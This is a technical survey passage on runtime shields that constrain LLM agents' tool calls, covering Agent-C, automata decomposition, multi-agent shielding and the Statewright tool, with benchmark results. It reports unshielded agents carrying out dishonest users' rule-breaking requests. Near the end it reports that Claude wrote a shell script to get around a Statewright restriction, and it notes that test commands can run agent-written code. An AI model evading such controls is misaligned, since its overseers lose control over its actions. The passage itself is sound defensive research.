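Theorem 7 also covers a fairly narrow question. Suppose the shop has a daily cap of \$1,000 for each recipient and someone adds a second cap of \$2,000. The second cap is redundant because it will never block a payment that the first wouldn't. But a checker that considers each rule separately will find that each cap can block a payment. To detect the redundancy, it would have to compare the rules with each other.

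### Keeping the whole trace

Agent-C, the system from Kamath and colleagues, stores every call instead of a status for each order. Each record contains the tool's name, its arguments, its output and any relevant facts from the shop's database just before the call. The rules can refer to all of these. In Agent-C's notation, "refund each order only once" could be written as

`~sequence(refund(order_id=o1), True, refund(order_id=o2), o1 == o2)`

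This forbids two refund calls with the same order number, wherever they occur in the trace.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates both the trace and the rules into logical formulas. It then uses Z3 to check whether both can be true together, meaning that at least one continuation of the trace would obey the rules. Requiring every continuation to obey them would be too strict, since the agent could always break a rule later. Agent-C rejects the call if Z3 determines that there is no solution or doesn't find one within two minutes, so a slow check can block a call that obeys the rules but can't let a violation through.

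Agent-C can also check rules about what must happen later, such as "after opening a file, close it". While the file is open, the trace can still be completed correctly, so Agent-C lets the agent continue. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end-of-trace event and checks again. If the file is still open, the run ends with an error. As with the confirmation email, Agent-C can detect that a required action is missing but can't make the agent take it.

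The rules can call functions that read the tools' data to get facts that the trace may not contain. One of Kamath and colleagues' rules requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, and a function looks up how the customer paid. This works only if no other program changes the data between the lookup and the refund.

#### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues published their results in December 2025. They used τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and wrote another 17 tasks for each setting in which the user tries to get the agent to break a rule. For the two commercial models, the only baseline was the same agent without a shield:

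| Model and setting | Rules followed | Tasks completed within the rules | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

The first two columns of results cover the ordinary tasks, and the last covers the tasks with a dishonest user. Each setting has only 17 of the latter, so Claude's 29.4% is five tasks. In one of them, the unshielded agent tried to send a refund to the user's PayPal account instead of the original credit card, although its instructions forbade this.

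A shield that works as designed should produce the 100% scores, since it rejects any call that would break its formulas. The agents also completed slightly more tasks, which is a more informative result. The paper's headline figures for Claude's task completion are nearly six percentage points higher than its detailed results imply. Weighting the two settings by their number of tasks gives 66.1% without the shield and 69.3% with it, about the same gain as in the headline figures.

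Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard only on the open-weight Qwen3 models. On the largest of these, the agent completed 53.3% of retail tasks within the rules with Agent-C, 37.4% with AgentSpec, 9.6% with DynaGuard and 25.5% with no shield. On airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, with 38.7% against 35.8%, but it let the agent break rules in about a fifth of the runs.

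#### Checking longer traces

With the largest Qwen3 model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a shield. The difference was larger for the smallest model, whose retail tasks took 331 seconds with Agent-C and 149 without it. These times include the time the model spent writing and replacing rejected calls, so they don't show how long the solver alone took. Kamath and colleagues also don't report how checking time changes as the trace grows.

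In principle, checking a rule about pairs of calls can take much more work as the trace grows, because a trace of 40 calls contains 780 pairs and a trace of 1,000 contains 499,500. Agent-C reduces this work by letting Z3 reuse results from earlier checks, but it may still have to compare a new refund with every previous one. The per-order shield looks up only one status, however many calls the assistant has made.

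Keeping the full trace helps when the rules change. Suppose the shop decides at noon that customers who have already had three refunds that day need a manager's approval. Agent-C can apply the new rule to the morning's calls because it still has them. A shield that stores only a status for each order records which orders the assistant has refunded, but not when or for which customers.

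## Running small automata side by side

A shield that keeps one status per order already runs many copies of the same small automaton at once. It can also run a separate automaton for each of a shop's rules, such as a limit on emails or a ban on unapproved payments. Splitting one automaton into several that run side by side on the same events is called orthogonal decomposition.

*Statecharts* (Harel, 1987) introduced the best-known notation for running automata side by side. Dashed lines divide a box into parallel regions, and a system inside the box is in one state of every region at the same time. An event can change the state of several regions or only one. Harel's running example is a digital watch with six regions, one each for the main display, the first alarm, the second alarm, the chime, the battery and the light. Pressing one of the buttons in the mode for setting the time both turns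 on the light and leaves that mode, because two regions react to the same event. Harel notes that two regions with 1,000 states each would become a million states in an ordinary diagram.

### When splitting changes no decision

Suppose a shield runs $k$ automata with transition functions $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$ and stores their current states as a list $(q_1, \dots, q_k)$. When the agent proposes a call with event $e$, the shield takes two steps:

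1. It looks up $\delta_i(q_i, e)$ for every automaton. If any of these has no value, it blocks the call and leaves the whole list unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it runs the call and replaces every $q_i$ with $\delta_i(q_i, e)$.

This shield makes the same decisions as the product automaton. Both start with the list of start states. The product has a transition on a call only if all $k$ automata have one, so if the shield and the product hold the same list when a call arrives, they either both allow it or both block it. After an allowed call, both hold the same new list, so by induction they agree on every call.

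The product itself enforces what the shop wants under three conditions. Every rule must be a safety property, since no shield can enforce the others. All the rules must hold together, with none overriding another. And stopping must always be safe, meaning that a run that has broken no rule so far is permitted even if the agent does nothing more. Let $\mathrm{good}(P)$ be the set of good prefixes of a policy $P$. If stopping is always safe, these are simply the finite traces that $P$ permits, so for any two rules

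$$\mathrm{good}(P \cap Q) = \mathrm{good}(P) \cap \mathrm{good}(Q)$$

A call that is acceptable to each rule separately is then acceptable to both together, and the same holds for any number of rules.

Run side by side, ten unrelated three-state rules need 30 stored states, compared with 59,049 in a single product automaton. If each rule has two events of its own, the ten transition tables together have 60 entries, while the product's table has 1,180,980. An eleventh three-state rule adds three states instead of tripling the total. The error message can also name the broken rule, which is the one whose automaton lacks a transition.

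The shield must check a call against every automaton before it updates any of their states. Suppose one automaton enforces a \$1,000 cap on total refunds and another prevents double refunds, and the assistant tries to refund \$400 for an order it has already refunded. If the cap automaton updates before the other blocks the call, it will have counted a \$400 refund that never happened. Repeated attempts could leave too little room under the cap for legitimate refunds.

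Splitting doesn't always save states. The two refund rules need four states as separate automata but only three as one. A limit of 1,000 emails can't be split into smaller automata if they can't read each other's states. At least one of them has to block the 1,001st email, and that automaton needs a different state for each email count from 0 to 1,000. If it returned to an earlier state, it would allow emails forever.

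Harel's regions can do better because a transition can have a condition, such as "in G", that depends on the state of another region. Ten regions with two states each can then count to 1,023 if each region represents one binary digit and changes when all the lower digits are 1. Counting to 1,000 this way takes 20 states instead of 1,001. Drusinsky and Harel proved in 1994 that cooperating components can make a description exponentially shorter, in addition to any saving from nondeterminism.

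### One bit for each part of a rule

Rules about the past split into cooperating parts almost automatically. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, describe a program that turns such a rule into monitoring code, which they developed at NASA for testing software. The generated code keeps one bit for each part of the formula, recording whether that part is true now, and another for whether it was true one event earlier. It works because the past can be summarised one step at a time. For example,

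$$\blacklozenge F \text{ is true now} \iff F \text{ is true now, or } \blacklozenge F \text{ was true one event ago}$$

The rule $\mathit{refund} \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\mathit{verify}$ has four parts: the two events, "verified at some point" and the whole formula. Here is how a shield could use the bits, with 1 for true:

| Proposed call | verify now | verified at some point | refund now | rule holds | Decision |
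|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | block |
| verify | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | run |
| refund | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | run |

Havelund and Roşu's monitor reports a violation and keeps running. If the last new bit is 0, a shield would instead block the call and keep the old bits.

The memory is two bits per part, so this rule takes eight bits and a rule with ten parts takes 20. The work for each event is proportional to the length of the formula. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* reduces the memory further, to an amount proportional to the number of operators that refer to the past. The refund rule has only one such operator, and the next decision needs only one bit, "verified at some point". Other notations can need far more memory. Roşu proves that monitoring regular expressions with a "not" operator can take memory that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

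Havelund and Roşu's original method assumes that the system had always been in its first observed state before monitoring began, which would cause trouble in a shield. The assumption is sensible for a running program with a gate that is up or down, but a tool call is a momentary event. Suppose a shop wrote "refund only once" as "no refund if there was a refund before the current event". If a run began with a refund, the monitor would assume there had been an earlier one and reject it. The shield should therefore start with every "before" condition set to false.

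### Rules that override other rules

Suppose the shop decides to refund recalled products without verifying the order. A recall automaton with two states, "normal" and "recalled", can track whether a recall has been announced. But if the shield blocks whenever any automaton blocks, the order automaton will still block the refund when the order is unverified.

If the recall automaton overrules the order automaton, the refund runs, but the order automaton has no next state for it. If the order automaton stays in "unverified", the assistant can verify the order the next day and refund it a second time. To prevent this, the order automaton needs an extra transition from "unverified" directly to "refunded", with the condition that the recall automaton is in "recalled" (one of Harel's "in" conditions).

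The exactness proof still works with such conditions, as long as every automaton tests the list of states from before the event. The two automata have five states in total, while their product has six. However, the shop can no longer check or replace the order automaton separately, because its behaviour now depends on the recall automaton. In larger statecharts these dependencies can become hard to follow, since a transition in one region can also trigger a transition in another. Harel calls the exact meaning of such charts "quite a delicate matter".

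A policy that offers a choice between procedures needs similar care. The software team mentioned earlier could either get approval and then deploy, or deploy in an emergency and file a report afterwards. Once the agent deploys without approval, the shield should mark the normal procedure as failed, and it should block any call that would leave both procedures failed. Suppose the shield instead allowed a call whenever either automaton allowed it, and an automaton that would have blocked the call stayed in its current state. The agent could deploy under the emergency procedure and then ask for approval under the normal one, though neither procedure permits that sequence.

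### Two rules that block a task together

Conflicts are harder to find, because each automaton can be correct and the shield can still make a task impossible. Suppose the assistant has to read a customer's payment record and then send a summary to the bank. The shop has two rules:

- After reading a record, the assistant may not send anything until a manager has approved it. An approval given before the reading doesn't count, because the manager couldn't have known what the record contained.
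- After reading a record, the assistant may not ask for approval, because the request might reveal what the record contains.

Each rule needs a two-state automaton. For simplicity, assume that a manager who is asked always approves.

| Rule and current state | read | ask for approval | send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule, clear | run, go to waiting | run, stay in clear | run, stay in clear |
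| Approval rule, waiting | run, stay in waiting | run, go to clear | block |
| Secrecy rule, unread | run, go to read | run, stay in unread | run, stay in unread |
| Secrecy rule, read | run, stay in read | block | run, stay in read |

The assistant can finish the task with "read, ask, send" under the approval rule alone, or with "read, send" under the secrecy rule alone. Under both rules, it can still read the record, but then the approval rule blocks sending and the secrecy rule blocks asking. The assistant can keep rereading the record, but it can never send the summary.

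Looking ahead in each automaton separately reveals no problem, because each has a way to finish. A joint look-ahead searches the combined states, as in the safety games described earlier, with finishing the task as an added goal. It finds that the combination of "waiting" and "read" can never lead to a successful send, so it blocks the first read. Because the task requires reading the record, the joint look-ahead can also report before the first call that the rules make the task impossible.

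The early warning is especially useful if the assistant has another way to handle the case. Suppose it may hand the case to a colleague, but only before reading the record. The joint look-ahead would block the read and keep the handover available, whereas the two separate automata would allow the read, after which the assistant could no longer hand the case over.

Roşu calls a safety property persistent if every permitted trace can be extended to a longer permitted trace. Both rules are persistent, but if the tool opened each record only once, their combination would not be, because no call could follow "read". Roşu notes that every safety property contains a largest persistent one, which remains after removing every trace that leads to such a dead end. When the assistant can reread the record, however, the combined rules are persistent but still useless, and a look-ahead that only checks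 for some permitted next call would miss the problem.

Control engineers studied such conflicts long before anyone built shields for language models. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, survey a theory called supervisory control, in which a supervisor switches some of a system's transitions on and off. In 1988, Wonham and Ramadge, in *Modular supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, asked when several supervisors, each responsible for one restriction, can replace a single one. The standard test is that they must not conflict. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the sets of completed runs that two supervisors allow, and let a bar over a set stand for all the beginnings of its runs. The supervisors don't conflict if

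$$\overline{L_1 \cap L_2} = \overline{L_1} \cap \overline{L_2}$$

This is the earlier equation about good prefixes, applied to runs that finish the task. The trace "read" belongs to the right-hand side but not the left, because each rule on its own is satisfied by some completed run that starts with "read", while no completed run satisfies both rules.

Engineers can resolve a conflict between supervisors without merging them. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune propose adding a coordinating filter, computed from a reduced model that keeps only the details relevant to the conflict. The shop's filter could be as simple as a rule against reading the record. The theory is harder when supervisors can't observe every event. In *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation*, Komenda and Masopust (2023) were still looking for conditions under which separate supervisors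 do as well as a single global one.

### What it costs to check combinations

Finding a conflict means checking whether several automata have a trace in common. Kozen proved in 1977 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so a program can solve it with polynomial memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With $k$ automata of $n$ states each, the obvious search visits up to $n^k$ combinations of states.

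Checking whether any trace satisfies all the automata is trivial for pure safety rules, since the empty trace obeys all of them. It becomes hard when the trace must also reach a goal, such as a successful `done` call. Splitting an automaton therefore saves storage and lets individual decisions take little computation, but looking ahead can still take a lot of computation in the worst case.

The shop may not have to search the whole product. If two rules share no events, the assistant can finish what each requires in turn without interference. The program needs to look ahead jointly only within groups of rules that share events. If ten three-state rules form five such pairs, the program searches at most $5 \times 9 = 45$ combinations instead of 59,049. A limit on the total number of calls would link all the groups.

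### Combining shields while a robot moves

Shields for robots and vehicles give some idea of how much time splitting saves. The experiments described here all used simulated control tasks without a language model.

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. They divide the area around the robot into a grid, where each square has one possible rule, "never enter this square". Which rules apply depends on which obstacles the robot can see. The coarsest grid has 400 squares, so preparing a shield for every possible set of obstacles would mean solving $2^{400}$ problems.

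Their dynamic shield instead prepares one small shield per square. At each step, it takes the shields for the squares that contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. It then removes actions that could lead to a dead end, and repeats this until nothing changes. This removal is necessary because shields can have no allowed action in common even if each one always allows at least one. Corsi and colleagues give an example of two shields that share no action at one state, much as the approval and secrecy rules share no way to finish.

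This procedure provably excludes no controller that obeys both rules and never gets stuck, because any such controller uses only actions that both shields allow. The search can therefore start from those shared actions and only needs to remove some, instead of solving the whole problem again.

On a personal computer, the preparation took about three minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. During operation, steps took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. In tests on 70 random navigation tasks per grid size, recomputing the whole shield at every step was up to five times slower, with the largest difference on the finest grid.

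A fivefold gain would not carry over directly to the refund assistant. The robot's rules all concern the same position and direction, so combining them creates no new states. But each of the shop's rules has its own memory, so a joint look-ahead still has to search the combinations of those memories.

The robot's shield also has to handle rules that change during a run. When an obstacle comes into view, the new shield may have no safe action at the robot's current position. The robot then keeps using the old shield until a new one covers its position. This is safe because the obstacles don't move and the old shield already treated everything out of sight as forbidden. A shop that adds a rule partway through the day lacks this protection because the new rule may forbid something the old shield still allows.

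The robot never hit anything, as the construction guarantees, but it sometimes got stuck without making progress. The record example has the same weakness, since rereading counts as a permitted next step.

### Budgets and agents that can't see each other

A shared budget is not a problem if one shield handles every call. For 20 orders with a \$1,000 cap on combined refunds, the shield can run 20 three-state automata and one cap automaton with 1,001 states. Together they have 1,061 states, while the product automaton can have up to 3.5 trillion. Both approaches make the same decisions because the cap automaton reads every refund.

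Now suppose the shop runs two assistants with separate shields, and neither shield receives the other's events. If each assistant proposes a \$600 refund, each shield allows it as within the cap, and the shop pays \$1,200. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give an abstract version of this problem. Two agents each have a value of 0 or 1, and only two 1s together are unsafe. If each shield checks only whether its own agent's value could be part of a safe combination, the shields let both agents switch to 1.

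Their remedy is for each shield to accept a value only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. Neither agent can then switch, even though one switching alone would be harmless. The shop could similarly give each assistant a \$500 limit. The total would never exceed \$1,000, but neither assistant could pay a \$600 refund, even on a day when the other paid nothing.

Agents can have more freedom if they rely on each other's shields. Brorholt and colleagues demonstrate this with a line of cars in which each must stay less than 200 metres behind the next without hitting it. Their first attempt, a separate shield for each car, fails because a car can't stop the one behind from crashing into it. They therefore let each car's shield assume that the car behind will keep its distance, which that car's own shield guarantees. The assumptions run in one direction along the line, so no shield's guarantee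 depends on itself.

With three cars, two of them controlled by agents, a single central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate shields took three seconds. The researchers had to reduce the maximum distance to 50 metres to make this comparison. For the full 200 metres, they stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A separate shield for the full distance took 6.5 seconds to compute, and because the cars are alike, the researchers could reuse it for a line of ten.

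Separate shields are faster, but a central shield may permit more, since it can allow combinations of actions that are safe only together. The separate shields must have at least one allowed action in common in every state, or the combination isn't a valid shield. A person also has to choose what each shield guarantees to the others, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". For two refund assistants the choice is easy, because each can guarantee to stay within its half of the budget.

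Separate shields don't always reduce the number of states. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) studies agents that move on a small grid, see only part of it and can't communicate. The method first builds a global machine that specifies which joint moves are safe, then derives a local shield for each agent. Since an agent can't tell which state the global machine is in, each state of its shield is a set of global states that fit what the agent has seen. If the global machine has $n$ states, a local shield can therefore have up to $2^n$. The shield is split to let each agent decide alone, and the paper reports no computation times.

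The agents moved at random among the actions their shields allowed. Without shields, two agents on a four-by-four grid collided in 72.7% of runs, and three agents collided in 96.9%. With the less restrictive of the two shields tested, there were no collisions, but what the agents could see made a large difference:

| Agents | How far each could see | All reached their targets | Shield had no safe action to offer |
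|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 squares | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 square | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | nothing | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 squares | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 square | 25.6% | 41.4% |

The more restrictive shield always allowed some action, usually staying put, but at most 5.5% of its runs on this grid ended with all agents at their targets. A shield that lacks information either blocks too much or runs out of safe options. This may be unavoidable for robots that can't communicate. But when two refund assistants work for the same shop, the shop can send all their calls through one shield and let every automaton read every event.

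## Nesting automata inside one another

Running automata side by side suits rules that all apply at once, but much of an agent's work happens in phases, and several phases may use the same routine. Hierarchical decomposition handles this by putting one automaton inside a state of another. *Hierarchical State Machines* (Yannakakis, 2000) defines the result as a finite state machine whose states can themselves be machines. Unfolding it means replacing each of those states with a full copy of the machine inside it, and repeating until only ordinary states remain. The unfolded automaton accepts the same traces, so nesting can make the diagram smaller but can't make any new rule enforceable.

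### Fewer arrows or fewer states

Suppose a coding agent works in six phases: plan, edit, test, review, merge and deploy. Each phase has one working state, and a manager must approve the result before the agent moves on. The approval routine has five states: asked, under review, changes requested, approved and refused. A flat diagram needs $6 \times (1 + 5) = 36$ states.

The user may also revoke the agent's access at any moment. A flat diagram needs a "revoke" arrow from each of the 36 states to a state called "stopped". In a statechart, the rule-writer can draw one box around all 36 states and a single arrow from the box to "stopped". This saves 35 arrows but no states, because the agent can still be in any of the 36 when the user revokes access.

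The single arrow also prevents the rule-writer from leaving the revocation arrow out of one of the 36 states, which would be dangerous. If a tool call has no arrow, the shield blocks the call. But a revocation comes from the user, so the shield can't block it. In a state without the arrow, the shield would probably ignore the revocation and let the agent carry on.

The approval routine is the same in every phase, so the diagram can include it once and refer to it six times. *Formal Analysis of Hierarchical State Machines* (Alur, 2003) calls each reference a box. The diagram now has six working states, six boxes and the routine's five states, for a total of 17. A seventh phase would add only a working state and a box, instead of six states. Nesting saves states only by reusing the routine, so it would save none if every phase had its own kind of approval.

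The savings multiply when routines call other routines. Alur's example is a digital clock with a cycle of 24 boxes for the hours. Each hour box refers to the same cycle of 60 minute boxes, and each minute box refers to the same cycle of 60 states for the seconds. The diagram has 144 boxes and states in total, but it unfolds to 86,400 states.

Yannakakis shows how far this can go with a chain of $d$ levels. The lowest automaton, $M_1$, has two ordinary states joined by one arrow. Each higher automaton, $M_i$, has two boxes joined by one arrow, and both boxes refer to $M_{i-1}$. Let $N_i$ be the number of states in the unfolded $M_i$, and $L_i$ the number of events it takes to get from the first to the last. Then

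$$N_i = 2N_{i-1} = 2^i, \qquad L_i = 2L_{i-1} + 1 = 2^i - 1$$

If every arrow stands for sending an email, ten levels enforce a limit of 1,023 emails. The diagram has only 20 boxes and states but unfolds to 1,024 states. In general, if the automata have at most $n$ states each and the nesting is $m$ levels deep, the unfolded automaton has at most about $n^m$ states.

### Running a nested automaton

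The shield can run the diagram without unfolding it. It stores its position as a stack that lists the boxes it is inside, outermost first, followed by the ordinary state it has reached. *Analysis of Recursive State Machines* (Alur, Benedikt and colleagues, 2005) defines four kinds of step. On an event, the shield can move to another state of the same automaton, enter a box, leave a box, or leave one box and enter another. It adds an entry to the stack when it enters a box and removes one when it leaves.

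Here is the coding agent finishing its edits:

| Event | Stack before | Stack after |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits a file | edit | edit |
| The agent asks for approval | edit | edit approval, asked |
| The manager opens the request | edit approval, asked | edit approval, under review |
| The manager approves | edit approval, under review | edit approval, approved |
| The agent starts the next phase | edit approval, approved | test |

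The diagram contains the state "approved" only once, so the state alone doesn't determine what comes next. The shield goes to "test" because the stack contains "edit approval". If the stack contained "plan approval", the same event would lead to "edit".

For the email limit, the stack records whether the shield is in the first or second half of each level. This takes ten bits, the same as an ordinary counter would need.

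Nesting creates a new way for an automaton to become nondeterministic. If someone added an arrow for "start the next phase" from "approved" back to "asked" inside the approval routine, the shield would have two next states for that event, one inside the routine and one outside it. Alur's definition of a deterministic nested automaton rules this out.

### Checking without unfolding

To check whether the agent can ever reach a forbidden state, a shop could unfold the diagram and search the result, but the unfolded diagram may be exponentially larger. *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines* (Alur and Yannakakis, 2001) presents a search that avoids the unfolding. The search explores each automaton once, records which of its exits the agent can reach, and reuses that record whenever it reaches another box that refers to the same automaton.

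For the coding agent, the search goes through the approval routine once and finds that both "approved" and "refused" are reachable. It can then treat each of the six approval boxes as a single step with two possible outcomes. For a chain of 30 levels, it examines 60 boxes and states instead of about a billion.

If every automaton has a single entry, the search takes time proportional to the size of the nested diagram. If automata have up to $k$ entries, the time can grow by a factor of $k^2$, because the program may have to search an automaton again from each entry. Alur, Benedikt and colleagues reduce this time by searching backwards from the exits when an automaton has fewer exits than entries. A routine with 1,000 entries but only two exits, "approved" and "refused", is therefore still quick to check.

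Some questions also depend on the surrounding phase, such as whether the agent can use the shell in a routine that it started while planning. In *Verification of Succinct Hierarchical State Machines*, La Torre, Napoli and colleagues (2007) study diagrams that attach facts to the boxes as well as to the ordinary states. These diagrams can be exponentially smaller, but checking them is generally exponentially harder. The old bounds on checking still hold for one subclass.

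A shield that plays the game against its tools needs more than a list of each routine's reachable exits. It also needs to track which sets of exits the agent can keep the outcome within, whatever the tools do. A routine with $e$ exits has $2^e$ sets to check, so this is easy for the approval routine, which has four, but not for a routine with 30 exits.

### Mixing nesting with parallel automata

A shop may want nested workflows and parallel rules in the same shield. Alur, Kannan and Yannakakis worked out what this costs in *Communicating hierarchical state machines* (1999). The table gives the complexity of deciding whether an automaton can reach a given state:

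| Arrangement | Complexity class | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One flat automaton | NL | time proportional to its size |
| One nested automaton | P-complete | polynomial time in the size of the nested diagram |
| Flat automata side by side | PSPACE-complete | polynomial memory, but exponential time in the worst case with known methods |
| Nested automata side by side, with no parallel parts inside them | PSPACE-complete | the same |
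| Nesting and parallelism mixed at every level | EXPSPACE-complete | exponential memory in the worst case |

The fourth row applies even to two nested automata. A program can pair two flat automata state by state, but there is no similarly efficient way to pair two nested ones, because the two may be at different depths when an event arrives.

In the last row, unfolding can cause doubly exponential growth. If each automaton has $n$ states, up to $w$ automata run in parallel at each level and the nesting is $m$ levels deep, the number of states can grow as

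$$n^{w^m}$$

With $n = 3$ and $w = 2$, this gives 6,561 for three levels and about 1.9 quadrillion for five.

Yannakakis warns that these lower bounds may be too pessimistic. The constructions behind them reuse parallel components so heavily that exponentially many run at once, which few real systems do. One of the two exponentials also disappears if all the parallelism is kept at the top level, or if parallel automata synchronise only through their top-level events and hide everything nested inside them.

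Nesting can't replace parallel automata. *A Comparison of Succinctly Represented Finite-state Systems*, by Brenguier, Göller and Sankur, shows that some systems have a much smaller description as parallel automata and others as nested ones.

### Facts that cross a phase boundary

Phases such as plan, edit and test nest well because the agent's current phase already encodes much of what the shield has to track. If the agent can edit only in the edit phase and can deploy only after passing the test phase, then an agent in the deploy phase must have passed the tests since its last edit, so the shield doesn't need to store that fact separately.

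Other rules depend on details from an earlier phase. Suppose the agent may edit only files that it read while planning. With 20 files, there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sets of files it could have read by the end of planning. When the shield leaves the planning box, it removes that box from the stack and keeps no record of the phase except which exit it used. The planning automaton would therefore need a separate exit for each set.

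A nested automaton can remember facts by staying inside the boxes that represent them, but it must then use those facts in reverse order. Suppose an agent makes $n$ changes, each of type A or type B, and must later undo them from last to first. The diagram can have $n$ levels, each with one box for A and one for B. The agent enters an A box by making a change of type A. Inside, it makes and undoes all the later changes, then leaves by undoing the change that brought it in. Because the box records the type of that change, the diagram grows only in proportion to $n$.

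If the agent instead has to undo the changes in their original order, the shield needs the oldest fact first, but that fact is at the bottom of the stack. Alur notes that a nested automaton must be exponentially large to check that one string of $n$ binary digits repeats another in the same order.

The refund rules contain this copying problem. Suppose 20 orders are divided into ten pairs and the assistant verifies one order from each pair, so that each choice records a binary digit. The assistant then requests one refund from each pair, taking the pairs in the same sequence. The shield may allow all ten refunds only if the assistant makes the same ten choices again. Combining a small nested automaton for the refund rules with a small flat one that enforces this pattern of calls would give a small nested automaton for copying strings. No such automaton exists, so any nested automaton for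 the refund rules must grow exponentially with the number of orders.

The shop should therefore keep the order statuses in per-entity monitors that run alongside the nested workflow. Checking a workflow together with one flat rule also remains manageable. If $|H|$ is the size of the nested diagram and $|M|$ the size of the flat automaton, Yannakakis bounds the size of their combination by

$$|H| \cdot |M|^2$$

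One factor of $|M|$ comes from pairing the workflow's states with the rule's states, and the other from making a separate copy for each state the rule might be in when the agent enters a box. A three-state rule could make the workflow about nine times as large. But if the flat automaton is the product of ten three-state rules, $|M|$ may be 59,049 or more, and its square is about 3.5 billion.

### Agents that start other agents

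Some agents can start a sub-agent, a separate agent that does part of the task and returns a result. In 2026, pi-subagents, an extension for a coding agent, began letting sub-agents start their own sub-agents if they have the right tool. If each agent waits for the one it started, the shield can treat a sub-agent as a box. Every sub-agent might follow the same plan-edit-test diagram, which would then contain a box that refers to the diagram itself.

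Alur, Benedikt and colleagues use the term recursive state machine for an automaton that can call itself in this way. Its diagram is finite, but its stack can grow without limit, so it unfolds into infinitely many states. No finite automaton can replace it, because a replacement would need a separate state for every depth of nesting, just as the library's rule needed one for every number of outstanding loans.

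The shield needs a stack to record the phase where each waiting parent agent stopped, because the parent must resume in that phase. With three possible phases for each of $n$ waiting agents, there are $3^n$ possible combinations to distinguish. A counter would be enough if the shield only had to match starts with returns.

An unlimited stack is easier to check than the unlimited counters in Ray's undecidability proof. Alur, Benedikt and colleagues can decide whether a recursive machine reaches a given state in time

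$$O(n\theta^2)$$

where $n$ is now the size of the diagram. To find $\theta$, take the smaller of the number of entries and the number of exits for each component, and then the largest of these values. The method works despite the infinite number of states because, as with ordinary nesting, the program only has to learn which exits of each component are reachable from which entries.

Alur points out that it is undecidable whether two pushdown automata (finite automata with a stack each) accept any trace in common. No program can answer this in every case when the two stacks are independent. Two rules about sub-agents usually avoid this problem because both their stacks grow when a sub-agent starts and shrink when it returns. A checker can then combine the two stacks into one, with a pair of facts at each level.

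The simplest solution is a depth limit. *Release notes* (2026) from agent-workflow, a program that runs agent workflows, describes a default limit of four nested sub-workflows. If the shield's stack could hold at most four positions and each position had three possible phases, it would have

$$3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$$

possible stacks, so a finite automaton would be enough.

A depth limit doesn't restrict how many sub-agents run at once. An agent that starts five sub-agents and continues without waiting creates several stacks, which brings back the problem of mixing nesting with parallelism. Sub-agents also need a shared record of refunds, so that none can repeat a refund its parent has already made.

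### Statewright

Statewright is a tool that limits what coding agents can do in each phase of their work. Cochran (2026) introduces it in *Show HN* with a three-state workflow. In the planning state, the agent has tools for reading but not for editing. In the implementation state, it can make edits up to a size limit and run some shell commands. In the testing state, it can use the shell only for test commands. Each state also limits the number of iterations and lists the permitted transitions.

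The language model requests a transition, and ordinary code grants or refuses it. For example, a guard can block the move from implementation to deployment if the tests haven't passed. If the agent tries to edit while planning, it gets a message that names the phase, lists the tools it can use and explains how to move on. The model must also give a reason for each transition, and Statewright keeps these reasons in the run history.

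The machines Cochran describes are flat, since each state contains a list of tools rather than another machine. When Cochran introduced Statewright, it ran everything serially, and chaining and parallel runs were planned for later. Nesting would save nothing in a workflow with three states and no repeated routine, but it would be useful if several phases or workflows needed the same approval routine. Agno, another agent framework, already supports this kind of reuse. Its release note *Compose complex pipelines with nested workflows as workflow steps* (2026) describes using one workflow as a step in several others.

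Cochran tested Statewright on problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, using small models with roughly 13 to 20 billion parameters. The project's GitHub page, Statewright, reports that agents using the same models completed all ten tasks with the tool and two of the same ten tasks without it. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 1,400 experiments. But Cochran hadn't published the code for choosing the tasks, scoring the patches and running the controls, so other people couldn't rule out a favourable selection. Models below 13 billion parameters could follow the phases but couldn't keep enough context to make accurate edits.

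The test also doesn't show that blocking forbidden calls caused the improvement. In these experiments, the model received descriptions of only the tools available in its current state, and Cochran attributes the measurable gains to this shorter list. The plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead leaves every tool visible and blocks a forbidden call when the agent tries to make it. Its users may get the same restrictions without the same gain in completed tasks.

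Cochran reports that Claude once wrote an elaborate shell script to get around a restriction, and Statewright blocked it. Test commands are harder to restrict because, like other scripts, they can run code that the agent wrote in the implementation state. The test result that a guard checks should come directly from the test runner, not from the agent.
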